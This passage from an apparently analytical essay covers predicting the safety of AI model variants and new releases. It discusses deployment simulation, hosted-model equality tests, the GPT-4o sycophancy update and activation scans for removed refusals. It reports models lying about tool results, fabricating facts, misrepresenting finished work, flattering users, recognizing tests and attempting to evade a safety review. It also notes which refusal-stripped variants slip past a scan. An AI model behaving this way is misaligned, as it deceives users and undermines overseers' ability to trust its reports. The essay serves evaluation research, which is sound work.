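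A change of instructions led Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to post antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler on the social network X in July 2025. In its apology, xAI blamed an update to the code that prepared the bot's input, not the underlying language model. The update had added old instructions that the company no longer meant to use, and they were active for about 16 hours. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering.

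Outsiders could not check this explanation by rerunning the bot with and without the update. If it is correct, a safety test of the same weights under the previous instructions would not have revealed the problem. Evaluators of a hosted service therefore need to know when its instructions change, and they may have only a few hours to retest.

### Reasoning switched on and off

Some models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and users can turn this "thinking" mode on or off. The Qwen3 models are useful for studying its effect because the same weights work with the mode on or off. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that led to an unsafe final answer in two studies.

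| Qwen3 model | Study | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7B | *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4B | *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8B | *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* | 18.3% | 20.0% |
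| 8B | *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) | 35.4% | 41.4% |
| 14B | *When Models Outthink Their Safety* | 32.3% | 35.6% |
| 32B | *When Models Outthink Their Safety* | 30.9% | 41.5% |

Thinking raised the unsafe rate in all seven comparisons, by 1.7 to 10.6 points. The smallest increase, for the 8B model in the first study, could be due to chance. That model scored much worse in the second study than in the first, with or without thinking. The first study used a 4-bit copy of the model, and the prompts may also have differed, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

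*SafeRBench* (2025) found that thinking increased risk in the 0.6B model and the largest model (235B), but made mid-sized models safer and more likely to refuse. The result for mid-sized models conflicts with the other findings, which may be because the studies used different prompts and measures.

According to *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025), Qwen3-8B still reasons to some extent when thinking is turned off. On a set of competition maths problems, its answers averaged 4,062 tokens with thinking off and 11,394 with it on. The comparisons with thinking on and off are therefore between more and less reasoning, and may understate the effect of having none.

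Asking a model to reason through its prompt is a different change and may have a different effect. In a smaller test by Gringras, this request changed the scores of five models from other families by −0.4 to +5.5 points on questions about truthfulness, bias and factual knowledge. Few of those questions asked for anything harmful. Reasoning could plausibly help a model avoid a biased or false answer but also lead it to justify a dangerous one.

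### Which effects can carry over

An average effect can be extended to untested models if it has the same direction and a similar size in all the tested ones. Of the effects described here, that of the number of earlier tasks comes closest to meeting this condition, at least on the proportional scale, but the evidence is thin. The seven models were not a random sample. Even if they had been, the share of models that become less safe after 20 tasks could still be as high as 35%, according to the sampling formula at 95% confidence.

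The effect of map-reduce on sycophancy can't be extrapolated, because both its size and its direction varied. The evaluator has to test the model and the scaffold together.

The evaluator of Larch could find out which kind of effect a new configuration has by running a refusal test on four models, each with and without it. An interaction is the difference between two differences, so it includes the errors of four measured rates. If each rate is near 50% and comes from a separate set of 400 prompts, the standard error is 2.5 points for each rate and 5 points for the interaction, which gives the interaction a 95% margin of about 10 points either way. This is precise enough to detect the 35.6-point gap between Opus and Llama 4 under map-reduce, but not an interaction of 5 points.

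Small interactions may be tolerable when the model is well below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10%, a Larch model complies with 2% of harmful requests in the standard configuration, a new toolset adds 1 point on average, and no tested model differed from that average by more than 3 points. The predicted rate with the new toolset is 3%, or 6% in the worst case seen so far, still under the threshold. If the model started at 8%, the same worst case would be 12%, so the evaluator would have to test the combination.

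### Is the hosted model the tested one?

All these comparisons depend on the evaluator knowing which weights produced the answers. Gringras had to discard 2,000 sycophancy records labelled Gemini 3 Pro because Gemini 2.5 Pro had produced them. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* had included Gemini and reported that all three scaffolds improved average resistance to sycophancy by at least 2 points, but only the critic scaffold did in the corrected analysis.

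A hosting company may also quantize a model to save money, or otherwise change it, without telling its customers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical check for such changes that needs only the model's answers. The tester sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to the hosted service and to a trusted copy of the weights, and collects several answers to each prompt from both.

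The test then compares pairs of answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same character or token. Let A be the average count for two answers from the trusted copy, B the average for two from the service, and C the average for one of each. The test statistic is

A + B − 2C.

If both sources run the same model, a mixed pair should match as often as any other pair, so the statistic should be close to zero. If A and B are both 20 but C is only 14, the statistic is 12. To see whether chance could produce a value that high, the tester can shuffle the labels "trusted" and "hosted" among the answers many times and recalculate the statistic each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a value at least as high as the original, the tester concludes that the two sources differ.

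With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting that someone had quantized a model or added a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in its text). It also had a better than even chance of detecting a light fine-tune. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 hosted versions of four Llama models from nine companies, for less than a dollar each. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. One company's version of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose versions all passed, although according to the paper the company did not see the results before publication.

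The 20 versions that passed may still differ from Meta's, because the test misses some changes. The result also depends on the prompts. One company's Llama-3.1 8B passed on prompts from Wikipedia but failed on programming and chat prompts. An evaluator concerned with safety should therefore include the harmful requests from the safety test among the prompts.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) did this in an audit of "shadow APIs", third-party services that claim to offer official models. It used the same test on three providers, with two sets of maths and science questions and two sets of harmful requests. It also used fingerprinting, which is meant to identify a model from its characteristic answers. On the maths and science questions, one provider's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both differed from the official versions. The paper warns that passing the test doesn't certify a service, because the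 test covers only the sampled prompts.

If a hosted model fails a comparison with a trusted copy, the evaluator can no longer assume that the original safety result applies, and should run the safety test on the service directly. The failure doesn't show that the hosted model is less safe, since a harmless change of style would also alter the text. For a model whose weights are secret, outsiders have no trusted copy to compare with. They can save answers from the official service on the day of the safety test and compare later answers with those, which will often reveal a change but not its cause.

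## Does the next release behave like the last?

A company that hosts a model usually replaces it several times a year, so its releases form a family ordered in time. An evaluator of the next release therefore has a record of how the previous one behaved with real users, which a list of fine-tunes doesn't provide. The simplest extrapolation is that the next release will misbehave as often as the last one did. This is a reasonable guess if little has changed, but developers make new releases to change the model.

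### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) compared this guess with a more elaborate forecast in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They all work at OpenAI and studied its models.

Their method, *deployment simulation*, starts from real conversations with the current model. The researchers pick user messages at random and cut each conversation off after that message. The new model then writes the next reply, and a grading model checks it for misbehaviour. The share of replies that show a given kind of misbehaviour is the forecast for how often it will occur after release. Once the new model is public, the same grader reads real conversations with it, so the researchers can measure the forecast's error.

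The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It forecast the rates of 20 categories of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. Eleven concern harmful content or unhealthy relationships with users, and nine concern conduct such as inventing facts or lying about what a tool returned. The data exclude business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the rates may not hold in those cases.

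Replaying real conversations makes it harder for a model to recognize a test and behave differently. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts, it labeled at least 98.9% of the transcripts in each group of conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones.

The replay covers only one reply, so it can miss problems that build up over several turns. In early trials, though, the researchers saw no meaningful gain from simulating more turns. Tool use is harder to replay, because a new model may ask for a file or web page that the old one never opened. For coding tasks, the researchers had another model simulate the missing results, using a copy of the code and records of earlier tool calls. When a GPT-5.4 judge had to pick the real transcript from a pair, it chose the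 simulated one 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing.

### How the previous rate did as a forecast

The table gives eight of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies. The previous-rate forecast for GPT-5.4 is simply the figure for GPT-5.2.

| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, simulated | GPT-5.4, actual | Closer forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | Simulation |
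| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | Simulation |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | Simulation |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | Previous rate |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | Previous rate |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | Previous rate |
| Conceals uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | Previous rate |
| Misrepresents finished work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | Previous rate |

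Simulation was the closer forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, and the previous rate was closer in the other nine. Williams and colleagues had predicted that simulation would be better on average, but the result did not support this prediction (p = 0.66). If the two forecasts were equally good, a result at least this favourable to simulation would occur about two times in three.

That test gives most weight to common misbehaviour. It scores a forecast by how improbable the forecast makes the observed count, so a modest error in a frequent category outweighs a large error in a rare one. The simulation lost about 70 times as much on fabricated facts, which it forecast poorly, as it gained on extremism, where its forecast was much closer in relative terms. Three categories (fabricated facts, lying about tools and calculator hacking) account for nearly all of the overall difference, so the result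 is weak evidence about the other 17.

The simulation's largest error was on calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Using the previous release's rate as the forecast would also have been too low, by a factor of three.

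To find the cause of such errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the model and conversations were the same, any remaining gap had to come from the simulation itself. This gap explained most of the largest errors. Using conversations from the older release contributed much less, and would have caused an error of at most about 2.5-fold by itself. The researchers suspect that the replies came from software that differed from the live service, and say they have since fixed this. If so, the next forecasts should be noticeably better, which outsiders could check if OpenAI publishes them.

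Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. They revised them on 20 April, after the release and after improving the simulation, but before looking at the results. They discovered that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. Correcting the error changed simulation from looking better than the previous rate on average (p = 0.20) to looking slightly worse.

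The researchers deserve credit for publishing a correction that made their own method look worse. But OpenAI chose the categories, its models produced and graded the replies, and outsiders can't repeat the main experiment because the conversations are private. The nearest substitute is WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Replaying 100,000 of these for each model predicted the direction of change between releases 64% of the time. The predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent conversations.

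### Why the guess works best where it is least needed

A forecast that reuses the previous release's rate of misbehaviour is off by the factor by which the rate changes. If misbehaviour doubles, the forecast is half the true rate. Simulation also has errors, but they don't necessarily grow with the change. The previous rate is therefore the more accurate forecast only when the change is smaller than the simulation's error.

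The results for GPT-5.4 follow this pattern. Simulation was closer than the previous rate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the nine steadier categories. The first comparison is biased towards simulation, because the categories that changed most are those where the previous rate did worst. Even if the two forecasts were equally good, simulation would be closer in at least eight of 11 categories about 11% of the time.

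An evaluator also could not have used this division before the release, because nobody yet knew which 11 rates would change. An evaluator who knew a rate would stay the same would not need a forecast. Evaluators need forecasts for the categories that are about to get worse, where the previous rate is by definition too low.

A new kind of misbehaviour has no previous rate to extrapolate from. Calculator hacking, for example, first appeared with GPT-5.1, so GPT-5 had no record of it. Williams and colleagues report that an automated search of simulated GPT-5.1 replies would have found it before release. They showed this afterwards, for one fairly common behaviour, so it is limited evidence that the search would find the next new misbehaviour.

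Conventional tests were a weaker baseline than the previous release's rate. OpenAI keeps sets of prompts that made earlier models misbehave, and compares each new model's score on them with the old model's. Over three releases, these scores predicted the direction of 7 of the 13 larger changes in harmful content, which is close to chance, while simulation predicted 12. Getting the direction right may matter more than the exact rate to a developer who mainly wants to know which problems are getting worse.

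An evaluator could also combine the two forecasts by multiplying the real GPT-5.2 rate by the simulated change from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, since Williams and colleagues give simulated rates for both. This should improve the forecast because a constant bias in the simulation cancels out. For hate, the simulated rate rose from 14.3 to 25.1, a factor of 1.76. Applied to the real rate of 17.8, this gives 31.2, which is closer to the actual 39.0 than either forecast alone. Over the nine categories with the necessary figures, the typical error (the geometric mean) is a factor of 1.39 for the combination, 1.48 for simulation and 1.65 for the previous rate. Nine categories from one release are too few to show that the combination is better.

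Even a large simulation provides little evidence about very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Old conversations also can't show how people will use abilities that the old model didn't have.

### An update that passed its tests

Developers also change models without renaming them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and supported impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this version reached the public.

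The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Combinations of prompts and tools pose the same difficulty, except that here the options were parts of a training run.

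Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's mathematics, coding, chat and personality. It also ran safety tests, mostly for harm by malicious users, and a trial with a small share of real users. The automated results were generally good, and users in the trial seemed to like the model. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and was researching related problems.

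Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impression against the favourable numbers and decided to release the model, which it later called the wrong decision. User ratings were a particularly poor check for sycophancy, because people often like to hear that they are right.

The rollout ran from Thursday 24 April to Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI knew from user feedback and internal monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

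An evaluator who extrapolated from the earlier GPT-4o would have missed the change too. The model had five major updates in a year, and the first four gave no particular warning about the fifth. OpenAI did not require a measurement of sycophancy that could be compared across versions. It has since promised to add one, and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics are good. A deployment simulation might have caught the problem if someone had searched the replies for new faults as well as counting the known ones.

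### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview

A dangerous capability can also change between checkpoints that share a name. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the first checkpoint completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer checkpoint did so in 6 of 10.

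The success rate doubled, but ten attempts are very few. The 95% interval for the first checkpoint runs from 7% to 65% and for the second from 26% to 88%. To test the difference directly, suppose that the checkpoints are equally good and that chance decided which of the 20 attempts succeeded. There were nine successes in total. The chance that at least six of them would fall to the newer checkpoint is

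[C(10,6)C(10,3) + C(10,7)C(10,2) + C(10,8)C(10,1) + C(10,9)C(10,0)] / C(20,9),

which is 18%. Counting equally large differences in the other direction gives 37%. This result alone does not show that the newer checkpoint is better. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 30% to 60%, AISI would have needed roughly 40 to 50 attempts with each checkpoint. At up to 100 million tokens per attempt, that would use a lot of computing power.

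The first checkpoint never completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", while the newer one completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. If the first also had ten attempts, two equally capable checkpoints would produce a combined gain this large across both simulations by chance about 3% of the time. The newer checkpoint is therefore probably more capable, but the size of the gain is very uncertain.

AISI concludes that large jumps in capability can happen without a new release. For an evaluator, the change on Cooling Tower matters more than the doubling on The Last Ones, because three successes had already shown that the first checkpoint could carry out a whole network attack. That checkpoint failed all ten attempts at Cooling Tower, but this result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as high as 26%. A claim that Mythos couldn't complete Cooling Tower would therefore have been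 weak even for the tested checkpoint, and The Decoder reports that Anthropic gave its partners the newer one.

### When a new release is harder to read

Comparing two releases assumes that the test measures both equally well. Several categories in the GPT-5.4 study depend on a grader reading the model's written reasoning. "Fabricated facts", for instance, means stating something as true after indicating in the reasoning that it isn't. If a later model writes less of its reasoning down, its measured rates in these categories can fall even if its behaviour hasn't improved.

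GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, raises this problem. *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, by the analyst firm Futurum Group, describes a deployment simulation on more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI. Astra produced about half as many serious warnings as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and never tried to get around an automatic safety review, which Sol had tried to do in 5% of cases. But OpenAI reports in Astra's system card that the model is harder to monitor than Sol. Apollo, an outside evaluator quoted in Transformer, found that Astra recognized tests more often. Apollo therefore did not regard Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence in either direction.

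Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model behave better in it. In OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that often reasoned about how they were being checked respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were somewhat useful for ranking models even when their rates were wrong. OpenAI accepts that evidence good enough for one generation may not be enough for the next. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says that a model now needs a safety review before each new stage of use, and that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its standards.

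### A formal bound for a replacement believed to be no worse

Engineers often argue that a replacement is safe because it is at least as good as the system it replaces. French railway law requires a changed system to be "globally at least equivalent" to the old one, and American regulators have a similar test for new medical devices. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) worked out how much confidence in the new system we can draw from the belief that it is at least as good as the old one. Their main example is software that shuts down a nuclear reactor, and they measure reliability by the probability that the system fails when it is needed.

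Their calculation has four inputs:

- p, a failure probability that the old system probably doesn't exceed
- α, the assessor's doubt about that, so that the old system is at or below p with probability 1 − α
- c, the assessor's confidence that the new system is no worse than the old one
- n, the number of tests that the new system has passed without a failure.

Before any tests, the reasoning is short. The chance that the old system is at or below p and that the new one is no worse is at least c − α. In that case the new system's failure probability is at most p. In every other case the assessor knows nothing about it, and a cautious assessor assumes that it always fails. With w = c − α, the expected failure probability is at most

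wp + (1 − w).

Suppose p is 0.001, the doubt α is 1% and the confidence c is 90%. Then w is 0.89 and the bound is 0.111, more than a hundred times p. Nearly all of the bound comes from the 11% of cases the assessor knows nothing about.

A few tests reduce it quickly, because a system that always fails would not pass any of them. The worst remaining possibility is a system with some intermediate failure probability z, low enough to have a fair chance of passing n tests but high enough to be dangerous. The bound becomes

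[wp(1 − p)ⁿ + (1 − w)z(1 − z)ⁿ] / [w(1 − p)ⁿ + (1 − w)(1 − z)ⁿ],

with z set to whatever value makes the result largest. In the example, ten clean tests bring the bound down from 0.111 to 0.0051, and 1,000 bring it to 0.00104. But no number of clean tests can bring it below 0.001. The assessor has said only that the old system is probably no worse than p and that the new one is probably no worse than the old, and both statements would still be true if each system failed with probability exactly p.

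The same formula applies to a new release of Larch if each test is a harmful request and each failure is a harmful answer. Suppose the evaluator is 99% sure that the old release complies with at most 1% of such requests. The table gives the upper bound on the new release's expected compliance rate.

| Confidence that the new release is no worse | No tests | 10 clean tests | 100 clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|
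| 90% | 11.9% | 1.4% | 1.04% |
| 50% | 51.5% | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 91.1% | 11.4% | 2.1% |

Without tests of the new release, the answer depends almost entirely on the evaluator's prior confidence. After 100 clean tests, prior confidence of 10% and 90% gives bounds that differ by only about a factor of two. Running 100 refusal prompts takes much less effort than arguing about prior confidence, so there is rarely a good reason to skip them. After 300 clean tests, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence without using the old release's record, so that record adds little.

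Littlewood and colleagues know of no case where anyone has quantified the confidence c. For a bug fix they suggest 50% as a cautious value, since programmers' fixes succeed more often than they make things worse. OpenAI's figures allow a rough check for language models. Over the three releases after GPT-5, the rate of harmful content fell in 13 of 27 comparisons, or 48%. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, only 7 of the full 20 categories improved. Many of the changes were small, and rates vary from week to week within one release. Still, these figures don't justify 90% confidence that a given kind of misbehaviour will be no more common in the next release.

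Littlewood and colleagues show that reusing the full probability distribution for the old system's failure rate as the starting point for the new one is too optimistic, even if the new system is certain to be no worse. In one of their examples, the old system's expected failure probability is about 0.001. If the new system passes 100,000 tests, reusing the old distribution gives an expected failure probability of about 0.9 in 100,000, while the cautious bound is 2.6 in 100,000.

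The reason is that after clean tests, an assessor shifts belief towards the most reliable possibilities, and being no worse than the old system does not make the new one any more likely to be that reliable. The new system might be only as good as the old one if the old one is excellent, and better only if the old one is poor, by just enough to have a fair chance of passing the tests. This is consistent with everything the assessor believes, but it would make clean tests much weaker evidence that the new system is excellent.

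The bound can fall towards zero if the assessor has some confidence that the old system never fails. Such confidence may be reasonable for a small shutdown program that engineers can analyse completely, but it would be very hard to defend for a language model, which can give different answers to the same prompt.

The mathematics also assumes that the tests are independent and representative of real use. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) drops the first assumption, but the second is harder to drop. Engineers reused a navigation unit from the Ariane 4 rocket in Ariane 5, wrongly believing that the new rocket would place no greater demands on it. A more capable model can create the same problem, because people may give it harder and more dangerous tasks than they gave the old one.

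## Can features show which untested variants are dangerous?

After the evaluator tests 20 variants of Larch, 180 remain. Any money left over should go to the ones that most need a test, and the evaluator has to identify them from their *features*, meaning anything known about a variant before its full evaluation. Features include the variant's parent, its scores on other tests, its internal activity and its training data.

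### Learning from relatives

Suppose the evaluator tested two variants from one Larch lineage, and they complied with 31% of harmful requests on average. Twelve tested variants from another lineage averaged 18%, and the whole family averages 10%. The first lineage looks worse, but with only two variants tested, its high average may be due to chance.

*Partial pooling* draws each lineage's average towards the family's, and draws it further when there are fewer results. The estimate is

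w × (lineage average) + (1 − w) × (family average), with w = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Here n is the number of tests in the lineage and r is the correlation between two results from it. The denominator is the design effect from the discussion of random samples. With r = 0.2, w is 1/3 for two tests and 3/4 for twelve. The estimates become 17% for the first lineage and 16% for the second, so there is little reason to test one before the other. For a lineage with no tests, the estimate is the family average.

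The evaluator must estimate r from many lineages, because two lineages provide only one difference between averages. Han and Takahashi tested nine models from one lineage and five from another. They deliberately included some models that people had modified to be unsafe, so the lineage averages partly reflect which modifications they chose.

A lineage's average compliance rate can also be far from the rate of every variant in it. If 18% of the variants comply with 90% of harmful requests and the rest comply with 1%, the average is 17%. For a family like that, pooling the share of unsafe variants makes more sense than pooling the compliance rate.

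Matrix factorization uses more of the available record. Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, applied it to 2,934 models from a public leaderboard with about 21,000 questions. The method gives each model u a list of numbers m_u and each question i a list x_i. It predicts that the model answers correctly with probability σ(m_u · x_i), where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the lists until the predictions fit the known answers. To use lineage, the researchers added a penalty proportional to

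Σ A_uv ‖m_u − m_v‖²,

where A_uv is 1 if one of the two models derives from the other and 0 otherwise. The penalty keeps parents and children close together, so the method can place a new model near its relatives.

On 18 held-out descendants of Qwen 2.5-7B, the predicted scores had a correlation of 0.719 with the true scores (95% interval about 0.38 to 0.89). Averaging the results of each model's relatives gave a correlation of 0.367 (95% interval about −0.12 to 0.71). The intervals are wide because the test had only 18 models. On a larger test with 200 models of many kinds, the predicted scores had a much smaller advantage, with a correlation of 0.579 against 0.523.

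All of these scores measure capability. The benchmark that tests whether a model follows instructions about format and length may be the best guide to refusals. Among the Qwen descendants, averaging relatives' scores gave a correlation of only 0.175 on this benchmark, while matrix factorization reached 0.702. Tamura and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning and merging change instruction-following a lot and specialized knowledge much less. Refusals also depend on the last stage of training, so a variant's relatives are probably a poor guide to them too. The penalty also treats every link alike, so a light fine-tune on poetry counts as no closer to its parent than one that removes all refusals.

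### Filling in missing scores

A model's scores on some benchmarks can predict its scores on others, even without a lineage. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected the published scores of 84 leading models on 133 benchmarks. Only 23.3% of the possible scores existed. Their program, BenchPress, predicts the rest in four parts:

score ≈ overall level + model's offset + benchmark's offset + u · v.

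The lists u (for the model) and v (for the benchmark) hold two numbers each. BenchPress uses ln(s/(100 − s)) instead of the percentage s, so a rise from 98% to 99% counts as much as one from 50% to 67%. When the researchers hid known scores and predicted them, half of the predictions were within 4.6 points of the hidden score.

For new releases, their median error was 2.57 points when ten of a model's scores were revealed. This understates the error in predicting hidden scores, because the calculation counts each revealed score as a prediction with zero error. If ten of a model's 25 scores are revealed, the median of all 25 errors is the third smallest of the 15 real prediction errors.

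The main pattern in the matrix is general capability, and a benchmark named "Safety" was among the five that followed it least, so BenchPress may have less information for predicting safety scores. The researchers also kept only one configuration of each model so that BenchPress couldn't copy one variant's score from another. That was sensible for their purpose, but it removed the comparisons that an evaluator of variants needs. A quantized copy that kept its parent's maths scores but lost its refusals would seem easy for BenchPress to predict.

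BenchPress was less accurate for a model when the researchers removed other models with very similar scores. Removing other models from the same company had no clear effect. Similar behaviour therefore seems to be a better guide to capability than a shared developer, though the researchers didn't test shared parents.

### Comparing what the models write

Two models with the same score can give quite different answers. In *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space*, Helm, Acharyya and colleagues (2025) compared models by their answers. They sent the same prompts to every model and used another program to turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Models with similar embeddings are close together on a map, and an untested model gets the score of its nearest neighbour.

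This is one of the few such methods that researchers have tried on something close to safety. They used it to predict toxicity and social bias for 58 base models, fine-tunes and merges. With enough prompts, a model's nearest neighbour on the map was a better predictor than the average of its direct relatives. But toxic language is a different problem from help with an attack, so the result doesn't show that the method can predict refusals.

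The choice of prompts made a large difference. In another experiment, the team trained 50 small adapters, half of them on data that included questions about politics, and tried to tell from each adapter's answers which half it belonged to. Ten prompts about politics worked about as well as 50 on unrelated subjects. An evaluator looking for fine-tunes trained on dangerous chemistry data should therefore use prompts about chemistry.

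All the models on that map had to answer the same prompts, which is rarely true of published results. Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* that 59% of model pairs in one public store of evaluations have no benchmark in common. Their newer method compares every answer from one model with every answer from the other, and gives more weight to pairs of answers to similar questions. For example, it can compare an answer about making chlorine gas with one about making phosgene.

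On 45 models from that store, the method predicted scores on tasks a model had never taken with an average error of 0.070, where 1 is a perfect score. Matrix completion from scores alone had an error of 0.096. On another collection of 93 models, the two errors were practically equal, at 0.104 and 0.105. When a model in that collection had answered one question per task, the method's error was 0.137, against 0.292 for using the model's own score on that question. With eight questions per task, the model's own average was more accurate than the method (0.092 against 0.109), so prediction was no longer worthwhile. These tasks were mostly maths, translation, medicine, law and judging other answers.

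Safety tests are often short. If an evaluator can send a variant a few hundred harmful requests, the measured refusal rate will probably be more accurate than any prediction from neighbouring variants. Prediction is more useful for tests that take specialists days to run.

### Scanning a model's internal activity

An evaluator who has a variant's weights can examine its internal activity. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) describes a scanner that does this in 10 to 40 seconds per model. The scanner runs 16 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts through the model, such as a question about building an explosive device at home and one about building a birdhouse. It records the model's internal activity on each prompt and finds the direction that separates the harmful group from the harmless one. The score is the distance between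 the group averages along that direction, divided by the spread within the groups. A model passes if its score is above 3.5, so one with averages of 9 and 3 and a spread of 1.5 passes with a score of 4.

Messenger ran the scan on 14 models and separately gave each one 20 harmful requests. Models with higher scores tended to comply less, with a correlation of −0.546. The scan flagged six of the eight models that complied with at least 75% of the requests, and none of the six models that complied less often. One of the flagged models was Mistral-7B-Instruct, an ordinary official release that nobody had labelled as unsafe but that complied 95% of the time.

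These figures overstate the scan's accuracy. Messenger set the cutoff using the same 14 models, and with only eight dangerous models in the sample, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 35% to 97%. The results also depend on the definition of "dangerous". By Larch's threshold of 10% compliance, 13 of the 14 models are unsafe, and the scan flagged only six of those. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct passed the scan easily with a score of 5.67 but complied with 57% of the requests.

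The scores are noisy. Messenger recalculated them on random selections of the 16 pairs, and 62% of the intervals included the cutoff. The method also uses the same pairs to choose its direction and measure the separation, which inflates the result. One model's score of 8.37 was above its 95% interval of 3.64 to 7.95.

The two dangerous models that passed complied with 97% and 100% of the requests. One of them, DarkIdol, is a fine-tune advertised as uncensored. It still separated harmful from harmless requests internally, and no layer revealed a problem. This fits the evidence from fine-tuned and distilled models that a model can recognize a harmful request and still answer it.

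The other was a copy of Gemma 2 with its refusals removed. Messenger reports that a second check catches it by comparing the variant's direction with a clean parent's. A variant fails this check if the similarity is below 0.8 or the separation has changed by more than 20%. But at the layer the scan would normally use, the similarity was 0.83 and the change about 15%, so the variant would pass. It fails only if the evaluator also checks other layers, where the similarity drops as low as 0.70.

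The scan may also miss changes in behaviour in some compressed copies. Kadadekar found that the direction associated with refusal had barely moved even in 4-bit copies that had lost most of their refusals. Messenger found that the separation in one Llama model changed by at most 4.4% after quantization and presents this as robustness, but the separation might also stay stable when a model loses its refusals.

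### Predicting from the training data

An evaluator who has the dataset but no trained model can instead imitate the effect of training. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, ran each training example through the parent and averaged its internal activity into one list of numbers, h. They then added αh to the parent's activity while it answered a set of test questions, with α controlling the size of the change. If this makes the parent less safe, they predict that a model trained on the data will also be less safe.

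They tried this on Qwen3-14B, which gave unsafe answers 40.75% of the time before any training. The table compares the predicted rates with the rates they measured after real training.

| Training data | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions, including safety topics | 47.25% | 41.85% |
| General instructions, no safety topics | 52.10% | 44.85% |
| Secure code | 45.05% | 47.85% |
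| Insecure code | 44.85% | 45.40% |

The method correctly predicted that all four datasets would make the model less safe, but it ranked four of the six pairs of datasets in the wrong order. Its average error was 4.0 points, only slightly better than the 4.2 points from predicting no change.

Wang and colleagues also reported the best result over a range of values of α, but an evaluator who hasn't trained the model has no measured result to use in choosing α. In a related test on harmless preferences, training raised the share of answers naming Ronald Reagan as a favourite leader from 9.4% to 98.4%, but the method predicted only 22.0%. For New York as a favourite place, it predicted a rise from 75.8% to 83.0%, but the real share fell to 3.4%. Still, a keyword search and a language model reading the data had found nothing suspicious in any of these datasets.

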